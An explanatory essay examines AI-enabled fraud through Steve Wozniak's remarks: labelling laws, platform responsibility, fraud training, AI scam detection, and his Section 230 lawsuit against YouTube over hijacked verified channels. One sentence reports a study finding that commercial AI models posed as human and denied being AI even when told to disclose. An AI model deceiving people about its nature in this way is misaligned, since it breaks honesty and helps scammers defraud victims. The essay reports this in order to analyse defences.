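California's AI Transparency Act, as amended in 2025, was due to take effect on the same day in August. It applies to providers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. They must embed hidden marks in the images, video and audio their systems produce, give users the option of a visible label, and offer a free tool for detecting their own output. The Act doesn't cover text, so it doesn't apply to AI-written phishing emails.

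A fraudster won't label his own output, because the scam works only if the victim believes that a real bank, lover or relative is on the other end. He can also avoid tools that add a label automatically. Czybik and colleagues ran their whole attack with open models on their own machines, because they assumed a real attacker would want secrecy. Gressel and colleagues found that even commercial models, from every major vendor, would pose as human and deny being AI, including when a prompt told them to disclose it.

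Labels can still catch careless criminals. The provider adds the hidden mark, so it doesn't depend on the user's honesty. A platform could check for it before accepting an advertisement in which a celebrity promotes an investment. This should work better for videos than for phone calls, because a platform has the file and time to inspect it. Investment scams also account for most of the reported AI losses.

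Labels that show where content came from may hurt honest publishers. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) reports a finding from NIST, the US standards agency, that when a label marked the record of a piece of content's origin as incomplete or falsified, people distrusted even authentic content more than they did with no label. The opposite mistake also seems likely, because people who get used to seeing labels on AI content may take an unlabelled scam for the real thing.

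### A human editor and a responsible publisher

Wozniak had asked for a human editor on CNN, and he also told the BBC that whoever publishes AI-generated material should be responsible for it. This makes sense for a newspaper, where the editor can be identified and has a reputation to lose.

EU law in some cases accepts a human editor in place of a label. Usercentrics, which sells privacy-compliance software, points to an exemption from Article 50's disclosure duty for AI-assisted content that a person reviews before publication. The exemption covers text on matters of public interest for which somebody holds editorial responsibility. Wozniak wants both an editor and a label, but readers of an exempt article might never learn that AI had helped to write it.

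Wozniak's remedy works against fraud only if somebody can find the publisher. Barrington and colleagues report that the consultant behind the fake Biden call received a $6 million fine and two dozen criminal charges. The telecommunications company that transmitted the calls was fined $1 million. Romance-baiting gangs are much harder to reach. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 0.05% of the perpetrators are ever caught. For those cases, the useful question is whether the company that carried the scam should share responsibility, but it is unclear from Wozniak's formula whether a platform counts as a publisher.

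### Regulating large technology companies

Wozniak told CNN that regulation should be a list of things a company may not do, and compared it to the Bill of Rights, which limits the laws that Congress can pass. He said such regulation needn't stop anyone from doing business. He was gloomier when he spoke to the BBC. He thought the big technology firms "feel they can kind of get away with anything", and he expected the drive for money to beat the drive "for caring about us, for love".

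The EU's rules count against the strongest form of that pessimism, since legislators did impose duties backed by large fines. They also gave companies more time. Apart from the grace period for marking, the 2026 amendment moved the deadlines for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Usercentrics. Wozniak might see the delay as money winning, but it can also mean that the technical standards weren't ready. Enforcement will be a better test, but the grace period for marking has only just ended, so it is too early to judge.

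Even without lobbying, rules for AI developers would have limited effect on scammers, who can download an open model and run it privately. But scammers still need to reach their victims and collect their money. Telephone networks, advertising platforms and payment services are therefore a more promising target for regulation, because these services can block a scam whichever model was used. The fine for the company that carried the Biden calls, for example, didn't require any regulation of AI.

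### Teaching people to spot fraud

Wozniak also told the BBC that we can educate people to notice fraud and attempts to steal their personal information. Companies have been trying to teach employees to spot email scams for years, and many people still click on them. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) analyses 17 simulated phishing campaigns sent to 19,341 employees between 2016 and 2020. The employees clicked on 12.5% of the emails and reported only 5.6%.

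Anyone who clicked went straight to a page explaining the mistake. In the next campaign, people who had just clicked did so again 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who hadn't. A single lesson therefore leaves a lot of risk, though it may still have helped, since people who fall for one email are probably more likely to fall for another and might have done even worse without it.

Training people to recognise fake voices is also unpromising as a main defence. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* cites one study in which training sessions helped, but puts typical accuracy at 60% to 80%. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), 22 people listened to the openings of scam calls and did worse than chance at telling human speakers from AI. The sample was very small and the clips lasted only 10 to 15 seconds, but someone who thinks a frightened relative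 is on the line is unlikely to listen more carefully than a volunteer in a study.

It makes more sense to teach people habits that work even when the fake is perfect. *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (2026) suggests that families and friends agree on a codeword. Hanging up and calling the person back on a known number serves much the same purpose. For email, Francia and colleagues' results suggest asking whether the request fits how the supposed sender normally works, which is a better test than spelling. These habits are slightly rude and people will forget them under pressure, but they don't become less useful as the models improve.

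### AI that detects scams

Wozniak asked on CNN whether AI could spot the tricky messages that try to steal people's passwords, and answered, "It's never been used that way." This is wrong. In 1998 researchers at Stanford and Microsoft published a junk-mail filter that learned from examples which features marked a message as spam, and by 2015 Google was using neural networks in Gmail's filter. *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models* (2023), published in the same month as his interview, cites a May 2017 Gmail feature that Google said used machine learning to catch phishing early.

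His mistake is easy to understand, because people see only the spam their filter has missed. He may also have meant the new language models, which had been available to the public for only a few months. If so, his question was a good one. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), the earlier version of the study by Heiding and colleagues, found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected well over 90% of phishing emails with few false alarms, and flagged some that had looked harmless to people.

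Detection is much weaker when no single message looks suspicious. Gressel and colleagues ran romance-baiting conversations through three popular safety filters, which caught none of them. Those filters are meant mainly to find things like abuse and hate speech, so a purpose-built scam detector might do better. The test still shows why detection is hard, since a scammer may spend weeks being kind before he mentions money.

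Phone calls are harder still. As Barrington and colleagues point out, most tools for identifying synthetic audio work on recordings, not live calls. To warn somebody in time, a tool would have to listen to their private conversations, which many people would refuse even if it could save them money.

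## What did his lawsuit against YouTube decide?

In July 2020, Wozniak and 17 victims of a bitcoin scam sued YouTube and its owner, Google, in California. No court has yet decided whether the companies did anything wrong. The main result so far is a 2024 appeal ruling that blocked most of the claims but left one way for the case to continue. The obstacle for the plaintiffs is that US law rarely treats a website as the publisher of what its users post. That rule also limits Wozniak's proposal for AI, which is that whoever publishes AI-generated material should answer for it.

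### The bitcoin giveaway scam

The California Court of Appeal's *Wozniak v. YouTube, LLC* (2024) describes how the scam worked. Thieves hijacked a popular YouTube channel with a verification badge, the check mark showing that a channel belongs to the person or company it names. They renamed the channel after a technology celebrity or company and deleted its videos. Then they played footage of Wozniak, Bill Gates or Elon Musk speaking at a conference, as if it were live. Text around the picture promised that, for a limited time, anyone who sent bitcoin to a given address would get twice as much back. The senders got nothing back and couldn't reverse the payment.

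According to the plaintiffs, the thieves used bots to inflate viewer and like counts. YouTube's software recommended the videos to people whose activity suggested an interest in cryptocurrency, and YouTube sold the thieves ads aimed at the same people. The plaintiffs said the scam had run on YouTube since at least October 2018 and had used Wozniak's name and image since at least 8 May 2020. Thieves also hijacked his own channel.

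The scam used what the court describes as "pre-existing images and videos" in a false frame, so neither the scam nor the case depended on AI-generated video. In CBS News' *Steve Wozniak on fighting internet scams*, his wife, Janet, says the thieves took video of him talking about bitcoin and put "a nice frame around it" with a payment address. The lies were in the channel's name, the "live" label and the surrounding text.

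The judges assumed the plaintiffs' account was true, as they must when deciding whether a complaint can go ahead, but nobody has proved it in court.

### From the filing to the appeal

The plaintiffs filed the suit on 21 July 2020. In a statement released by his lawyers, Cotchett, Pitre & McCarthy, Wozniak complained that YouTube relied on algorithms, and said that people reporting a crime "MUST be able to reach humans capable of stopping it". The firm contrasted YouTube with Twitter, which had shut down a bitcoin scam within a day after a hack of 130 celebrity accounts. The comparison is a little unfair, because Twitter faced one sudden attack on its most famous users, while the YouTube scam kept reappearing on new channels. But the repetition also gave YouTube more time to learn to recognize the scam.

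Some reports get the plaintiffs wrong. BTW Media's *Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak wins fake video lawsuit v YouTube*, for example, lists Gates, Musk and Michael Dell as plaintiffs. The appeal opinion names all 18 plaintiffs, and those three aren't among them. The thieves impersonated Gates and Musk, which probably caused the mistake.

Some reports date the dismissal to 2021 and others to 2022 because the judge dismissed two versions of the complaint. On 2 June 2021 Judge Sunil Kulkarni of Santa Clara County issued a tentative ruling for YouTube, which The Star's *Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak can’t sue YouTube over Bitcoin scam* reported as a defeat for Wozniak. Kulkarni rejected that version of the complaint but let the plaintiffs rewrite it. They filed a new version in September 2021, with nine claims that included fraud, negligence and misuse of Wozniak's likeness. Kulkarni rejected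 it on 26 January 2022 without allowing another attempt, and the formal judgment followed on 4 May. This second dismissal ended the case in his court, and the plaintiffs appealed it.

The Court of Appeal gave its decision, in case number H050042, on 15 March 2024.

### Section 230 and the attempts to get around it

Kulkarni based both dismissals on Section 230, a 1996 US law that generally stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what other people post. So a website usually doesn't have to pay damages when a user posts a libellous letter, although a newspaper that printed the same letter might.

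The protection covers only information that comes from somebody else, and a service loses it if it "materially contributes" to what makes that information illegal. The standard example is Roommates.com, a site for finding flatmates. It required users to state their sex, sexual orientation and family status, and whom they were willing to live with. A federal appeals court held in 2008 that the site was partly responsible for the resulting profiles because it had forced users to give those answers.

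Wozniak's side argued that YouTube had failed to secure its channels, designed its features carelessly, failed to warn users, sold and recommended scam content, and misused personal information. These arguments failed mostly because the harm depended on the scam videos, which other people had made. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, illustrates this in *Section 230 Applies to Claims Over Hijacked Accounts (Except Maybe Verified Accounts)* by asking readers to imagine that the thieves had taken over the channels but left the videos unchanged, in which case nobody would have lost any bitcoin.

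The plaintiffs relied on earlier cases in which a company had failed to get this protection. In one, parents whose sons had died in a car travelling at more than 100 miles an hour could sue Snap over a filter that displayed a user's speed, because the filter was dangerous regardless of what anyone posted. In another, a rape victim could sue a modelling networking site for failing to warn her about two men, because the site had learned about them from an outside source. In a third, a woman could hold Yahoo to a promise to remove fake profiles of her, because one of its directors had made that promise to her personally. Google had made only general statements that its security was excellent.

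The plaintiffs said YouTube had knowingly sold advertisements to criminals who paid with stolen money. They cited a case in which Google had allegedly shared advertising revenue with the terrorist group ISIS. The court replied that the claim in that case was about giving ISIS money, regardless of what its videos contained. In this case, it said, YouTube had taken money from the scammers, and the plaintiffs were really objecting to what the advertisements said. A platform can therefore profit from a scam advertisement and keep its protection, at least if it doesn't help create the advertisement.

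This reasoning would defeat most lawsuits by scam victims against platforms, even where weak security was just as necessary to the crime, because a fraud nearly always depends on something the fraudster said. Wozniak might have had a better chance with a separate claim for the damage from losing his channel, but the negligence claim didn't distinguish his injury from that of the people who lost bitcoin.

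### The verification badges

The plaintiffs made more progress by arguing that YouTube had added false information itself. They said it had left its own check-mark badges on channels it knew thieves had hijacked, and had given at least one channel a badge while the scam was playing on it. The court agreed that, on these allegations, YouTube was responsible for the information in the badges.

The complaint still failed, because it didn't show how the badges had contributed to the fraud. Only seven of the 17 victims said they had relied on a badge. It was also unclear how often YouTube had verified a channel that was already showing the scam, and whether it knew about the hijacking at the time. The badges were even less relevant to Wozniak's claim about his likeness, because using his image without consent would be just as unlawful on a channel with no badge.

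The plaintiffs could hardly have supplied some of these details. Kulkarni had frozen discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence, until they produced a complaint that could get past Section 230. They therefore had to say what YouTube knew without being able to demand its records. But they didn't need those records to find out whether the other ten victims had noticed a badge. The appeal court said the grounds for the freeze had "shifted" and left the trial court to reconsider it.

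Goldman doubts that the badge theory is good policy. He argues that YouTube can't prevent every hack, and that it might stop verifying accounts at all if it had to pay for the consequences whenever someone hacked a verified one. This is a strong argument against treating a badge as a guarantee, but a weaker one against the narrower complaint that YouTube left badges on channels it knew thieves had taken. Removing a badge takes little effort, and a channel that changes its name and deletes all its videos isn't hard to notice.

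Goldman also accuses the court of misstating the law. The opinion suggests that a website can lose protection if it requires users to "provide information", but the Roommates.com exception concerned a site that required *illegal* information. Every site that hosts users' posts needs them to provide information, so Section 230 would protect almost nobody if the opinion were read literally. Goldman is right about the wording, but the badge ruling doesn't depend on it, since YouTube creates the badges itself.

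### Did Wozniak win?

The Court of Appeal reversed the judgment against Wozniak, so the headline of The Star's *Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak wins latest round in lawsuit vs YouTube* (2024) is defensible. BTW Media's headline that he won the lawsuit is wrong. The appeal judges told the trial court to reject the existing complaint again, but this time to let him amend only his claims about the badges. They expressed no opinion on whether an amended complaint would succeed.

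Wozniak's lawyer, Brian Danitz, and Goldman described the ruling very differently. Spoto (2024), in *Wozniak’s Success in YouTube Case May Cue Blue Check Liability*, quotes Danitz as saying that Section 230 "is not a get out of jail free card". Danitz called the decision important because courts read the law so broadly that such cases rarely get started. Goldman told Spoto that the court had treated the case as "an easy case" for Section 230, despite a vigorous attack on the law and substantial harm to consumers. On his blog, Goldman accused the plaintiffs' side of spin and wrote that they were "a long way from winning".

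Danitz and Goldman are partly talking about different things. The ruling does give future plaintiffs an opening, which is what interests Danitz, but Goldman is right about how much of this lawsuit survived. Felix Wu, another law professor Spoto interviewed, also expected Wozniak to struggle to show that the badges, and not simply the scam, caused the harm.

YouTube and other platforms soon used the ruling to defend themselves in Los Angeles lawsuits that accuse them of harming young users through addictive design, citing it in TikTok, ByteDance, Google et al.'s *Defendants’ Notice of Supplemental Authority*. Judge Carolyn Kuhl was sceptical. According to Spoto, she thought that letting Wozniak revise his claims showed that some design claims could survive Section 230. That is a generous reading, because the appeal court had rejected his design theory and allowed changes only to his claims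 about the badges. One of the addiction cases later ended in a trial verdict against Meta and YouTube. Fortune (2026) reports that Kuhl refused both companies a new trial in June and that YouTube planned to appeal.

### The 2025 interview and the case since then

The Court of Appeal refused to rehear the case in April 2024, and the case went back to Santa Clara County. Trellis' *Document Deep Dive* names Peter Kirwan as the judge there. In August 2025 CBS News reported that the lawsuit had been tied up in court for five years. News outlets don't seem to have reported an amended complaint, a trial or a settlement since then.

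Janet Wozniak told CBS that she learned of the scam when a victim emailed to ask when the money would arrive. She said she reported the video several times and asked YouTube to take it down, but YouTube wouldn't. Google replied that it takes abuse seriously, acts quickly when it detects violations, and gives users tools to report impersonation, which doesn't explain why her reports had no effect.

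CBS also interviewed Jennifer Marion, who lost 0.9 bitcoin, worth $59,000 at the time. That is about $65,000 per bitcoin, a price not reached until 2021, so she must have lost her money after Wozniak sued. She isn't one of the 17 victims in the case, but her account is the kind of evidence it needs, because the court had found too little to connect the badges with the victims' losses. Marion said she was on a well-known platform, watching "a video from a verified business", and compared it to a representative in a Google store pointing her to another company's special offer.

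Wozniak told CBS that Section 230 means platforms "have no liability at all" for what people post, and called the protection "totally absolute". That is too strong, since the court in his own case held that Section 230 may not cover what YouTube itself tells viewers about a channel. But his frustration is understandable, because the ruling allowed him to try again, yet after five years he was no closer to getting anything from YouTube.

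### What the case implies for AI impersonations

Section 230 protection depends on who made the content, and the technology they used makes little difference. If a fraudster generated a video of Wozniak with an outside AI tool and uploaded it to YouTube, YouTube would have the same protection as it had for the old conference footage, because someone else made the video. This would be true however convincing the fake was. A victim would need to point to something YouTube had added, such as a badge. The same reasoning might apply if a platform wrongly labelled a fake video as authentic, though the Court of Appeal didn't consider that.

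Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit* that Meta is using Section 230 to seek dismissal of a similar case, about fake investment advertisements that show the faces of real financial advisers. Under the reasoning in Wozniak's case, Meta has a strong defence if the advertisers made all the content themselves.

A platform's position is weaker if its own AI helped to make the advertisements. In Bouck, according to the lawyers Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, a court allowed a claim that advertisements generated with Meta's AI tools could be "the creation of Meta". They call this unprecedented and note that the court could have relied on the narrower ground that Meta had materially contributed to the advertisements. The court decided only that the claim was plausible enough to continue, but the decision should still worry any company that, like Google, both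 hosts videos and offers tools for generating them.

An August 2026 ruling may also make it harder for platforms to end such cases early. *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let 2,400 social media addiction suits proceed without deciding whether Section 230 protected the companies. The court treated the law as a defence against liability, not as immunity from being sued. In *section 230*, their collection of posts on the blog Techdirt, Masnick and Beadon object that the law's main benefit was getting bad cases thrown out at the start.

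The Ninth Circuit's decisions don't bind California's state courts, but Kulkarni had cited federal practice when he froze discovery. If state judges follow the new ruling, people who lose money to an AI impersonation may get a platform's internal records before a judge decides whether Section 230 applies. Those records could show when the company learned that thieves had taken over a channel, and why the channel still had its badge.
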